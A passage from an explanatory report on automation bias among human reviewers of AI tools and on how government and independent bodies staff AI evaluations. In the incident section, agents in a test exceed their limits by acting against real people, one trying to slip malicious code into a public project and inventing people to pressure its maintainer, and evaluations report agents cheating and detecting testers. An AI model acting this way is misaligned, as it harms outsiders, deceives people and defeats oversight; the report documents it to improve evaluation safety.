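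*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

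| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The AI's 30 per cent error rate is very high for a product in use, and ten correct suggestions in a row may have made the radiologists too trusting. As in Pakistan, the study compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice.

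A machine can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI missed something in 14 of them and marked something harmless in another 14. When it missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images less closely. This is probably the most worrying result for an auditor whose tool flags suspicious outputs, because the auditor may look less closely at the unflagged outputs, which contain the flaws the tool missed.

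### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Regulators have hoped that a doctor who sees why a program reached its answer will notice when the reason is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by giving about half of their clinicians heatmaps as well as predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heatmap from a model that was detecting age. The heatmap highlighted features such as bone density, well outside the lungs, which should have been a strong hint to ignore the model's prediction of pneumonia. When the models were biased, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 63.9% accurate, compared with 61.7% for those who saw only predictions, a difference that could be due to chance.

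A 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan found a much larger benefit from heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI ratings, and with AI ratings and heatmaps. The team secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings one step along the scale. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own, they followed a wrong one in 65 of 180 cases without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.56 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.71), where 1 would mean no difference.

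This result warrants caution. The heatmaps came in the last of the three readings, when the radiologists had already seen every image twice and may have learned that the AI made mistakes. The team had also altered the ratings by hand. If the heatmaps still reflected the network's original output, they may have contradicted the altered ratings, giving the radiologists a clue they wouldn't get from a real AI error. The study also included only six radiologists, all at one hospital, so it is weak evidence about radiologists in general.

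In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues ran a much larger study comparing kinds of explanation. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs, two of which the AI got wrong. Participants saw the AI's answer and confidence either alone or with a heatmap, a set of similar photographs, or an explanation written by a language model.

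| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations produced the best overall result but the worst result when the AI was wrong. They led people to follow the AI more often, which helped overall because the AI was right ten times out of 12. If the gains and losses per photograph stayed the same, written explanations would stop helping once the AI's accuracy dropped below about 61%, where the gain when it is right (13.4 × 0.61) roughly equals the loss when it is wrong (21.1 × 0.39). A trial that reports only average accuracy can therefore make an explanation look like a safeguard when it has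 only made people follow the AI more often.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with advice from GPT-4 or none. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more often than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct errors. However, GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't, so some of the benefit may come from better advice. The 7.2-point difference could also be due to chance after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

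In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists did better with explanations than with AI predictions alone. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7% and heatmaps added less than one percentage point, which wasn't statistically significant. An auditor should ask for separate results for cases where the AI was wrong.

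### Did the doctors in the skin study resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who identified skin diseases from photographs with AI advice that was wrong for about one in five images. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. News reports presented the results as good news about expertise. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe wrote that clinicians "were more likely to recognize the AI's mistakes".

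However, the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so even abandoning every correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion would have lowered their accuracy by only about 11.5 points. The lay people started at 69.7% on an easier task, so their accuracy could fall much further. Xu and colleagues accept that the two groups aren't directly comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The share of "deferential" participants was about 7 points higher among the students than among the physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13).

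A participant counted as deferential if all of their correct answers were on images the AI had also got right. A physician who ignored the AI could easily meet that definition. If she is right 11.5% of the time and the AI gets two images wrong, she has a 78% chance of getting both wrong too (0.885²). The measure therefore partly reflects lack of skill, so it is unsurprising that "deferential" physicians had done worse on their own.

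The physicians' accuracy rose most when they saw the AI's answer alone, by 25.8 points, and least when they saw written explanations, by 17.7, though chance could explain the difference. Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which would help a reviewer decide which cases to check again.

### Recruiters, bankers and cadets

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The study recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality,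 and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality.

The professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the discriminatory AI reversed it. Yet they followed neither AI very closely, choosing an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI gave that applicant a much better grade. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, rather than automation bias. Both descriptions seem partly right, since people can reject a lot of advice and still be swayed toward discrimination by the rest.

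The professionals' pay complicates the result, because they earned more when their chosen applicants performed well. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, including the discriminatory one. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They knew about the flaw but had no duty to correct it, so the experiment can't show what they would have done as auditors responsible for finding discrimination.

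*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied whether knowing about AI makes people rely on it less. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. The researchers suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident.

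The curve measures how much people relied on AI, not how often its advice misled them, because the advice was right or wrong at random and switching was often the correct decision. Only 25 participants answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly, so very few were real experts. The participants were also members of the public rather than security staff.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to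 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

The cadets knew more about AI, but in the adjusted analysis a person's AI background didn't significantly predict mistakes. Something else about them may have mattered, such as military training or a stronger interest in the task. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in that time.

### Which expertise protects a reviewer

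Reviewers can be expert in the subject, in AI generally, or in the tool they are using. The evidence is best for subject expertise, but such expertise offers only partial protection. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the AI was wrong. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong ratings in about 25 of 60 cases and the most experienced in 18 of 60, but with two radiologists in each group, chance could easily explain the gap. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases.

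The case for general AI expertise is weaker. The course in Pakistan had no comparison group, Horowitz and Kahn's curve describes reliance rather than errors, and AI background made no clear difference in the comparison with cadets. In earlier studies, data scientists misread interpretability charts, which is another reason not to assume that technical training protects people. Such knowledge is probably still of some use, because someone who has never heard that a model can pick up shortcuts has little reason to look for one.

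None of these trials isolates expertise in a particular tool, such as knowing that the hospital's X-ray program does badly on pictures from portable scanners. This knowledge should help a reviewer decide when to distrust the tool, but familiarity alone may make that harder. Dratsch's radiologists got to know their tool through ten correct suggestions, so they learned nothing about where it failed. A better introduction would show reviewers a range of the tool's known errors, including some it made with high confidence. The professionals in the discrimination experiment had a description of their AI's flaw but no practice in correcting it, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

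Skill at the task is also different from seniority. Both Xu and colleagues and the Milan team grouped participants by role or experience, but a senior doctor may rarely see the condition in question. An organisation choosing reviewers could measure their accuracy without AI and then test them with correct and incorrect AI advice, rather than rely on years of service.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

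A reviewer can avoid automation bias by ignoring the machine, which is a bad policy if the machine is usually right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

The paper's measure of algorithm aversion is hard to interpret. The paper reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, about 44% and 45%, but the totals behind these percentages seem to include every easy round with AI advice. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets should have had about 524 such rounds, and the paper counts 516. It defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who was already right, received matching advice and kept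 the same answer would then count as rejecting good advice. The true rate of aversion could be much lower.

A remedy for over-reliance can make decisions worse overall. Suppose a reviewer and a machine disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions, and the machine is right about 70 of them. The reviewer accepts 80% of the machine's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so she rejects 14 right answers and accepts 12 wrong ones, making 26 errors. A warning then makes her more sceptical, and she accepts only 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. She now follows bad advice half as often, but she rejects 28 right answers and accepts 6 wrong ones, making 34 errors.

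Whether the warning was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If following bad advice does five times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the total harm falls from 14 + (5 × 12) = 74 to 28 + (5 × 6) = 58. That weighting might suit an auditor whose tool wrongly passes a dangerous flaw. For an auditor who sorts through thousands of minor complaints, the extra rejections of good advice could matter more. Any test of a remedy should therefore report both kinds of error.

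### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The most common advice, also given in Zewe's article about the skin study, is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The trials offer only modest support for this. In Milan, radiologists who had already given their own rating changed it to match a wrong AI rating in 61 of 180 cases. Those who saw the AI's rating first followed a wrong one only slightly more often, in 65 of 180.

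In the skin study, seeing the AI's output first made physicians defer more, particularly those who received written explanations. The share of deferential physicians in that group was 19 percentage points higher, although the measure has the weakness described above. Final accuracy was about the same with either order.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 American clinicians did better seeing an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 designed to discuss diagnoses with them. Clinicians who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first had a final score of 82%, an adjusted difference of 3 points (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). But the researchers didn't plant errors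 in the AI's advice, so the trial is better evidence of average performance than of resistance to mistakes.

It also found that showing the AI a clinician's answers first influenced its analysis. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of a sample of cases when it hadn't seen them, and in 48% when it had. If an auditor tells an AI tool that she suspects a shortcut, the tool may repeat her suspicion, and she may mistake this for independent confirmation. She should record her view where the tool can't read it.

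I would still ask auditors to judge each case before seeing the machine's answer. Clinicians who did this in Everett and colleagues' trial took only about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. More importantly, judging first leaves a record of the auditor's initial opinion. A manager can then see how often she changed her mind and, when the correct answer becomes known, whether the changes were improvements.

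### Warnings and planted errors

A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a reviewer decide which answer to doubt. A warning about a specific case could, for example by showing that the program has been right in only 60% of similar cases. How useful such warnings are depends on how well they pick out the errors. Suppose a reviewer catches five of every ten errors by reading everything carefully, then starts checking only the answers that carry a warning. She may catch more errors if the warnings cover seven of the ten, but she will catch fewer if they cover only three. The mammography study suggests that people relax when a machine flags nothing, so designers should test how well reviewers catch errors in cases without a warning.

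The cadet experiment shows that people respond to labels about reliability. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both labels, so the label was no guide to its accuracy. The cadets' response would be reasonable if they could normally rely on such labels. Hospital reviewers who responded the same way could be misled by a supplier who described a program as extensively tested when the tests had measured the wrong thing.

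Another remedy is to plant occasional errors in the machine's output and see whether reviewers catch them. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking, and planted errors would give them a reason to continue. But practice alone may not be enough, since it didn't clearly help the auditors in the Redwood Research test.

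Planted errors are at least a good way to measure deference. With ten planted errors, a reviewer who accepts a third of wrong outputs has a 98% chance of accepting at least one, and a reviewer who accepts 5% has a 40% chance. As in a test of auditors, the organiser also needs controls, in this case correct outputs that look suspicious. Somebody must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone acts on them, especially in a hospital.

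### Second readers and more time

A second reviewer helps less if they make the same mistakes as the first. This is more likely when both use the same machine, because an error that looks convincing to one radiologist probably looks convincing to another.

The second reviewer should start without the machine's answer or the first reviewer's conclusion. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) found in *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making* that radiologists can overlook breast cancer when they have earlier diagnostic information about the patient. The European rule that two people must separately confirm certain biometric matches is less effective if both start from the system's proposed match.

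More time should help reviewers check evidence, but these trials don't show how much. In the harder aircraft rounds, people had seven seconds instead of ten and switched more often, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, an average of 12.5 minutes each, and the group with flawed advice still did worse. Extra time probably helps most when reviewers use it for checks such as looking up a test result or running an experiment. A reviewer who spends it rereading a persuasive explanation might become more convinced.

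AI meant to save reviewers time can also slow them down. In the mammography study, radiologists spent 34 seconds on images with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on images with none. An auditor with a fixed amount of time may spend most of it on the tool's false alarms and have little left for the outputs it did not flag.

### How far the results apply to auditors

The doctors in these trials made decisions about individual patients, while the auditor of the X-ray program judges whether the program itself is sound. She usually has days or weeks to do this, and she can test the program. Even if a heatmap makes one wrong finding look convincing, she can compare thousands of findings with radiologists' verdicts and see that the program fails at another hospital. She also expects to find faults, because that is her job. The radiologists in Milan followed a third of the wrong outputs, but that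 rate may not apply to auditors.

The results are more relevant when an auditor lets a machine make part of the judgement. She might use an AI agent to search 10,000 records for signs of misbehaviour, or read an AI-written audit before writing her own. She is then in much the same position as a radiologist who sees an AI rating, and she may be too reassured when the tool flags nothing. The Redwood auditors, who did so poorly, also had AI-written audits to read, though it is unclear how much these influenced them.

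Auditors also have disadvantages that doctors don't. A doctor often learns that a diagnosis was wrong when the patient returns or a laboratory result arrives. An auditor may never learn about a flaw she missed, so she can't easily tell whether she was right to trust a tool. The tools in the medical trials were also wrong in roughly a sixth to a half of cases, whereas a good audit tool might be wrong in one case in 50, which would give its user less practice in noticing its mistakes.

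What counts as subject expertise for an auditor also changes with the claim. Experience probably protects people from deferring to the machine mainly in the subject where they gained it, so a radiologist should be wary of a machine's answer about the network's internals, and an interpretability researcher of its answer about lungs.

For the X-ray program, the auditor could write down which faults she expects and which tests would reveal them before she opens the supplier's explanations. She could then run the tests and read any AI-written summary last. If she uses a tool to sort the program's findings, she should also check a random sample of the findings the tool passed. If 2% of those are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Someone would still have to recognise the error, so a radiologist should read the sample without seeing the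 tool's verdict.

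## Staffing a body that tests advanced AI

A government that wants to know what the most advanced AI models can do needs a team ready whenever a company finishes a new one, whereas a hospital can hire an auditor for a few weeks. The AI companies also want to employ the same people the government needs.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. These figures come from an undated page that refers to a December 2025 report, so they are no older than that. According to its progress reports, AISI took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team had passed 30 by May 2024.

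The American centre, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Gold's CNN article *‘It feels like early COVID’*, from about August 2026, reported roughly 30 staff and under $15 million a year in funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from 8 November 2026, puts the yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

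| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (December 2025 or later) | Roughly 30 (about August 2026) |
| Yearly funding | £66 million (December 2025 or later) | $10 million (November 2026) |
| Director | Interim (December 2025 or later) | Acting (November 2026) |
| Public reports | Still appearing (October 2026) | Halted (November 2026) |

The staff figures aren't quite comparable, because AISI's excludes its policy and operations teams, while CNN's figure for the American centre seems to include everyone. It is also hard to estimate pay from the budgets. Ten million dollars divided among 30 people is about $330,000 each, but that money has to cover computing and offices as well as salaries. AISI's budget has to cover its non-technical staff too.

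CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. ABC News reports that the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In May, according to Gold, the centre announced early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, then deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request. The White House also told it to stop communicating with the public and even to stop meeting with other agencies.

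By August, Congress was asking why the centre no longer published its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring it more money. Outsiders can't judge whether its testers are still as good as they were without seeing their work.

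### Who gets hired

AISI recruited several of its leaders from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Well-known leaders may make hiring easier. An AI policy expert told CNN that CAISI's director should be technical, politically astute and "a big enough name" to attract the right experts.

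Before the American centre changed its name, NIST advertised a less senior job there, designing and running evaluations. It used a fast hiring procedure reserved for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", in which every applicant who meets the minimum requirements goes forward to the hiring official without a ranking.

The lower of the two advertised grades required a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering. Unpaid work counted towards this, but education didn't. That seems sensible in a field where many people learned by building things. The general requirements were attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. The notice doesn't mention a practical test, such as finding a planted flaw, so hiring well depends largely on whether the hiring official can recognise a good evaluator.

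Four months after the deleted announcement, the shortage of candidates may no longer have been the main obstacle. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, none of which was hiring, and gives no reason. The centre also employs only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The citizenship rule is understandable for a body that works with intelligence agencies, but it excludes many of the people who know most about AI.

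### Contributing to an evaluation and running one

An institute can do useful work on an evaluation without being able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies three exercises, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, in which members of an international network of AI safety institutes tested models together. It records who designed the tests and who ran the models in each exercise.

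Kenya contributed substantially to the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Its staff wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and built tools for them. They also translated test material into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped analyse records from the cyber security tests. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform, using its own marking guides. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises.

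An engineer in Singapore probably lacks expertise in how fraudsters operate in Kenya. But no published evidence shows that Kenya could run its ten tasks on a new model without help.

The table counts only the exercises in which the reports record a role for the institute.

| Institute | Ran models | Led the exercise or part of it | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
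| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The EU AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing advanced AI models, was in nearly the opposite position to Kenya. In the third exercise it ran cyber security tests that others had designed, so it had engineers who could run an evaluation but may not have had any who could design one.

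National income doesn't explain the pattern, since Canada also has no recorded model runs. The number of people involved doesn't explain it either. Judging by the order of names on the published paper, Canada had about nine authors on the third exercise and the EU AI Office had about four.

The records have gaps, because the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Kenya and Canada may also have agreed to specialise. Adan and colleagues therefore don't claim that either country couldn't run the tests. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but the public record doesn't show that it has its own computing power.

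Buying hardware may not be enough. Adan and colleagues also describe a project in which hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, who designed the evaluation and did all the analysis. The work ran on a single consumer graphics card, but the hospitals lacked the expertise and institutional backing to do it themselves, and they had no authority over the design.

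Whoever runs the tests usually also chooses how to mark them. In the third exercise, AI models marked many of the answers and disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the marking. Disagreement was generally most common for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice bad marking in Kiswahili but had little control over the marking system.

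### Evaluators outside government

Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test advanced models. They can choose their own questions and usually publish faster than a government, but they depend on AI companies for access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. These companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units they use to bill for usage.

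Evaluators' access varies widely. Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. A short visit limits what evaluators can find, however skilled they are. An evaluator may also hesitate to publish a harsh report about a company whose next model it hopes to test. Refusing payment helps, but the evaluator still needs the company's goodwill.

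METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. This spreads scarce knowledge to governments that need it, but it could also lead all three organisations to miss the same problems. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

### How METR corrected Anthropic's account

METR's 2026 work on Anthropic is a good example of what a small, skilled team can do with unusual access. The team examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because if AI helps to build its successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

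In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

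The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR disputed how close those models were to the threshold, and thought they might already have crossed it.

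METR had been harder on Anthropic's previous report, finding in May that the February version of this argument didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey about AI use, which METR criticised for its sample size, wording and coarse questions. Someone who knew a lot about neural networks but nothing about surveys could easily have missed these flaws.

METR's own estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa adds that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

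The main evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

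Their guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration was even less certain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

METR's estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic's August statement was false. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the statement compared the pace of work with what it would be without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with an earlier period. The private version of the report is better evidence that the public wording was misleading, but METR could see that version only because Anthropic chose to share it.

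The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators explain that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used that right to remove most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and say whether they depended on anything removed. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

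Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Other people's summaries left out some of METR's caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the doubling but didn't say that it applied only to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz's widely read commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) presented the range from 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, although METR had only said that such figures wouldn't surprise it. Anyone relying on an assessment like this should read the evaluators' own wording.

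### Shares and former colleagues

People who understand advanced AI often learned about it at an AI company, and many AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. A tester who has kept those shares could lose money if a damaging report lowers the company's value. Shares in a rival would give her the opposite incentive. She may also have friends at her former employer or hope to work there again.

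The usual remedies are to disclose the shares, sell them or stay out of the affected tests. NIST's job notice required new staff to file a financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that. The disclosure is confidential, so it can help a manager assign work but doesn't help readers of the centre's reports. Requiring staff to sell is stricter, but it may put off good candidates, and shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell.

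Keeping people away from certain tests can leave a small institute short of staff. Thirty people in six teams average five per team. If two of the five biologists and chemists held shares in one company, only three could work on its models. With 100 technical staff, AISI can probably spare people more easily.

An institute could publish an audit card of the kind Staufer and colleagues propose. It could also disclose on the card whether anyone on the team had recently worked for the developer or held its shares, and how many people had stayed out of the audit for either reason. It could do this without waiting for an accreditation scheme to require it.

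### When a test affects real people

A body can be very good at measuring models without being skilled enough to run evaluations safely. AISI learned this in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a test in which AI agents tried to solve a cyber security challenge. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

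In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some of the developers' safeguards to see what the models could do. It says such settings have been common in evaluations of advanced AI. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't review that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

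Some of the instructions were also wrong, which led agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI hadn't thought it necessary to tell them not to deceive people. The institute had no system for watching the test as it ran. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour.

Better knowledge of AI models might not have prevented this, since AISI's list of publications shows that it already had relevant knowledge. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in a closed test environment had worked out which organisation was testing it. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. People at the institute knew that models look for routes their testers didn't intend, but the set-up of this test didn't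 adequately account for that. Somebody needed to be responsible for asking what the agents could do to outsiders, and to have the authority to delay the test.

AISI responded well in several ways. It found the problem itself, told the people affected and published an unflattering account of its mistakes. It now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access, and is introducing live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. By late September it had used simulations to test whether another model, GPT-6 Astra, would attempt similar attacks, and found that Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

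AISI also said it intended to have METR review the incident. METR is an obvious choice because few organisations could do the job. But it is AISI's partner, and it depends for access on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were involved. It would be hard to find a reviewer with enough expertise and no ties to AISI or either company.

A newer institute could avoid repeating AISI's mistakes. Before its first test with agents, it could ask an outside security expert to look for ways the agents might affect other people, and it could rehearse shutting everything down.

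### Choosing the team

A government can hire evaluators, borrow them or pay outsiders, but it will need at least some staff of its own. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that some risks are hard for anyone outside government to measure properly, such as whether a model knows classified information and might reveal it. Some American officials want to send testing to the National Security Agency, which already works with CAISI. Others told Gold that only CAISI has the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

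A secondee from an AI company would know current methods, including how to get the most out of a model. She would also return to her employer with a good idea of how the government tests the company's models. The testing body could reasonably let her improve tools and teach colleagues but keep her out of verdicts on her employer or its rivals. Academics on leave pose less of a problem, although they too may rely on company funding.

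Permanent staff remember what earlier tests missed. Adan and colleagues found that all 12 of the African evaluation projects they studied relied on temporary resources, such as grants or free computing credits, and they argue that a capability is lost when its project ends unless something outlasts the project. But permanent staff can fall behind, because someone who left an AI company in 2023 may know little about how it trains models now. The job at NIST was a compromise because the centre could extend the appointment for up to four years without advertising it again.

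CAISSI has separate teams for cyber security and for chemistry and biology, and AISI does research in both areas. A test about dangerous biology needs an engineer to run it and a biologist to judge what a high score would mean in a laboratory.

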